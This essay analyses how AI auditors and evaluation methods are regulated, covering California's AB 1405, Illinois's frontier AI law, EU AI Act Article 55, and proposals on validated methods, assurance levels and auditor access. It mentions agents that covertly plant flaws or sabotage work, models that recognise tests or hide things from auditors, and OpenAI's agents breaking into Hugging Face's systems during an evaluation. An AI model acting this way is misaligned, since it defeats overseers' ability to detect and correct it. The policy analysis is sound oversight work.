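The companion law covers validity in slightly more detail. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must describe to the state the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their protocols. An earlier version required documentation substantiating those claims, and enough detail for a third party to judge whether the audits followed recognised standards. Under the final wording, an auditor can describe a weak basis and still comply, and an auditor that makes no such claims seems not to have to describe anything. Auditors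 must also follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

Before the law passed, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that it was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, she warned that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that may prefer not to be audited, but the worry is reasonable. A customer may see a registration number in an advertisement as a sign of quality, even though the state's website must say that registration isn't an endorsement. But a registry also gives people somewhere to report misconduct, and it lets the state remove dishonest auditors before anyone has agreed on how to measure an auditor's quality.

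Illinois's law focuses on developers and applies most strictly to those with advanced models and annual revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Each of these developers must have a frontier AI framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether the developer complies with the section of the law on these frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A developer that follows its framework could presumably do well in such an audit even if the framework relies on an unvalidated test.

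The Illinois audit does have some force. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes with redactions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the report. The audit must also be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That wording resembles the general acceptance test that *Daubert* displaced and has the same weakness, because a profession can accept a method that nobody has properly tested.

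Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about tools. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The developer must evaluate such a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must try to make it misbehave through adversarial testing. Until there are European standards, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The best available lie detector would count as state of the art even if it performed close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

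There is a good argument for approving evaluators before methods. A law that listed particular tests would soon be out of date, while a competent and independent evaluator can change methods when the models change. But even a competent evaluator can't get reliable results from a bad method, just as a careful forensic examiner can't make bitemark comparison reliable.

Independence is also hard to guarantee. California allows designated organisations to take payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of arrangement is risky, and compare it to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. An AI developer could similarly hire a more lenient evaluator next time, without making any payment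 conditional on the result. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator.

### What to do when no validated method exists

Kalkar and colleagues want the rules to cover methods as well as evaluators. They argue that a method's credibility should come from empirical evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limitations, and that its origin, popularity and acceptance by professionals are not enough. They point to other fields where regulators already demand such evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, expects people who use computer models of reactor accidents to compare the models' predictions with experimental data.

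They divide the work among several bodies:

- Validation institutions, such as university laboratories or national measurement institutes, would test the methods and share their materials so that others could repeat the studies.
- A standards body would list approved methods and set the minimum requirements for an evaluation.
- Evaluators would have to show that their chosen method suits the question and the conditions.
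- A designation body would inspect some of their work and decide whether the justification was good enough.

Most of these arrangements don't exist yet for AI, so Kalkar and colleagues would introduce the requirements in stages. At first, the designation body would check only what it can already verify, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and quality management. Evaluators would have to use validated methods as they became available. Each designation would cover a defined category of work, so approval to assess AI tutors wouldn't extend to assessing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

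One of their rules could apply immediately. Evaluators should disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists for a question they have been asked. The bank's auditors might then write, "We found no sign that the agent plants flaws, but no validated method exists for ruling this out." Adding this sentence takes almost no effort, and it would keep customers from reading too much into a clean result.

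The rule probably has to be mandatory, because otherwise an evaluator who admits this will lose business to one who doesn't. It also needs a definition of "sufficiently reliable". One approach, drawn from the engineering standards, is to require stronger evidence when the customer will use a clean result to justify removing another safeguard. Even then, the disclosure could become a standard warning that nobody reads, since at present it would apply to many of the most important questions about advanced models. It would be more useful if evaluators also had to state what they do know, such as which kinds of planted faults the method has been tested on and how many it missed.

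Kalkar and colleagues also suggest testing evaluators on simulated cases, if possible mixed into their normal work so that they don't know which cases are tests. For an AI audit firm, the simulated case could be a model organism presented as an ordinary customer's agent. If a firm received ten of these in a year and caught the fault in all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26%. If 30 firms used the same method and together caught all 300 faults, the bound for the method would fall to about 1%, provided that the cases were independent and the faults resembled real ones. The tests would also need to include some models without faults, to count false alarms.

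### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should also show how much the auditors had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

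Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI companies. They think the most advanced of these companies should aim to reach level 2 soon. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

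The levels make it harder for a company to describe a quick look at its documents as a full audit. However, they mainly grade how much access the auditors have and how little they rely on the company's word, rather than how often their tools are wrong. Auditors at level 4 could be certain that a company had shown them everything about a model and still not know whether the model was hiding something, because the company might not know either. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect the validity of their evaluations, but a customer who saw only the level couldn't tell how well the auditors had done so. The bank would need to know both the level and how well the tests work, because even an excellent test is of little use if the company can choose which version of the model the auditors receive.

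Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. They note that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues' rule that a finding covers only a defined service has a similar effect. Approvals of methods could work the same way. If a new model is much better at recognising tests, an approval based on last year's models might lapse until someone repeats the validation study.

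*Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI and would gain business if the proposal succeeded. But the paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a body that could withdraw accreditation from organisations like these.

### How an approved method becomes a checklist

Both groups worry that audits will become box-ticking. Kalkar and colleagues expect evaluation to become a lucrative business, which could reduce it to streamlined checklists that lack scientific rigour and ignore the setting.

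This can happen even if the approved method was originally good. Suppose the standards body approves a set of 100 imitation jobs for detecting sabotage, after a careful study showed that it caught most saboteurs. Vendors then know which test their agents have to pass, and some may train their agents on similar jobs. The study's error rates will no longer apply to those agents. Evaluators also have little reason to look beyond the 100 jobs, because investigating a strange file elsewhere would take unpaid time, and completing the approved list lets them defend the result if something goes wrong later.

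If every evaluator chose methods freely, customers couldn't compare results, and a company could look for an evaluator whose preferred test its model happened to pass. A sensible compromise is to combine fixed requirements with some freedom for the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before they start, document and justify any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory findings. Brundage and colleagues want a standardised process in which auditors can still choose their methods and change the scope when new issues come up. They also want to protect the audit criteria against gaming, which for the bank's test might mean keeping many of the imitation jobs secret and replacing them regularly.

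The open part is hard to validate because its results depend on what the individual tester thinks to try. The bank should base its estimate of the remaining risk on the fixed part, which has a measured miss rate, and treat the open part as an extra chance to find problems.

### Three researchers, six days and seven questions

An approved evaluator with a validated method can still fail if the company gives it too little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three researchers carried out what Goyal and colleagues call the sole external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

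Some of these limits are defensible. Agreeing on the questions first makes it harder for investigators to pick whatever looks most dramatic afterwards, and a short investigation can inform the public while the incident still matters. But fixing the list at seven questions left little room for new ones that came up during the investigation. The ban on querying the model was probably more damaging, because the researchers couldn't vary the situation to find out why the agents acted as they did and had to infer the reasons from other evidence.

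The law didn't give anyone more authority. Goyal and colleagues explain that California did not require the incident to be reported, because the state defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and this break-in began during one.

Access problems also affect ordinary customers. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside company for data about the agency's own automated system. When state auditors asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers, which delayed the audits. The bank could be in the same position because it depends on its vendor for the training records.

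In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with access similar to an employee's. This would give evaluators more information, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there were already tensions over publishing the findings. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Using both would be better than relying on either alone, since outside auditors could raise questions that embedded evaluators have the access to answer.

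Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration body that would make binding decisions in disputes over access. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome of an evaluation, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information. Reports would separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluators couldn't assess. California's AB 1405 includes part of this idea by requiring an auditor to list in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access available. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited, so the bank would have to ask its vendor for a copy.
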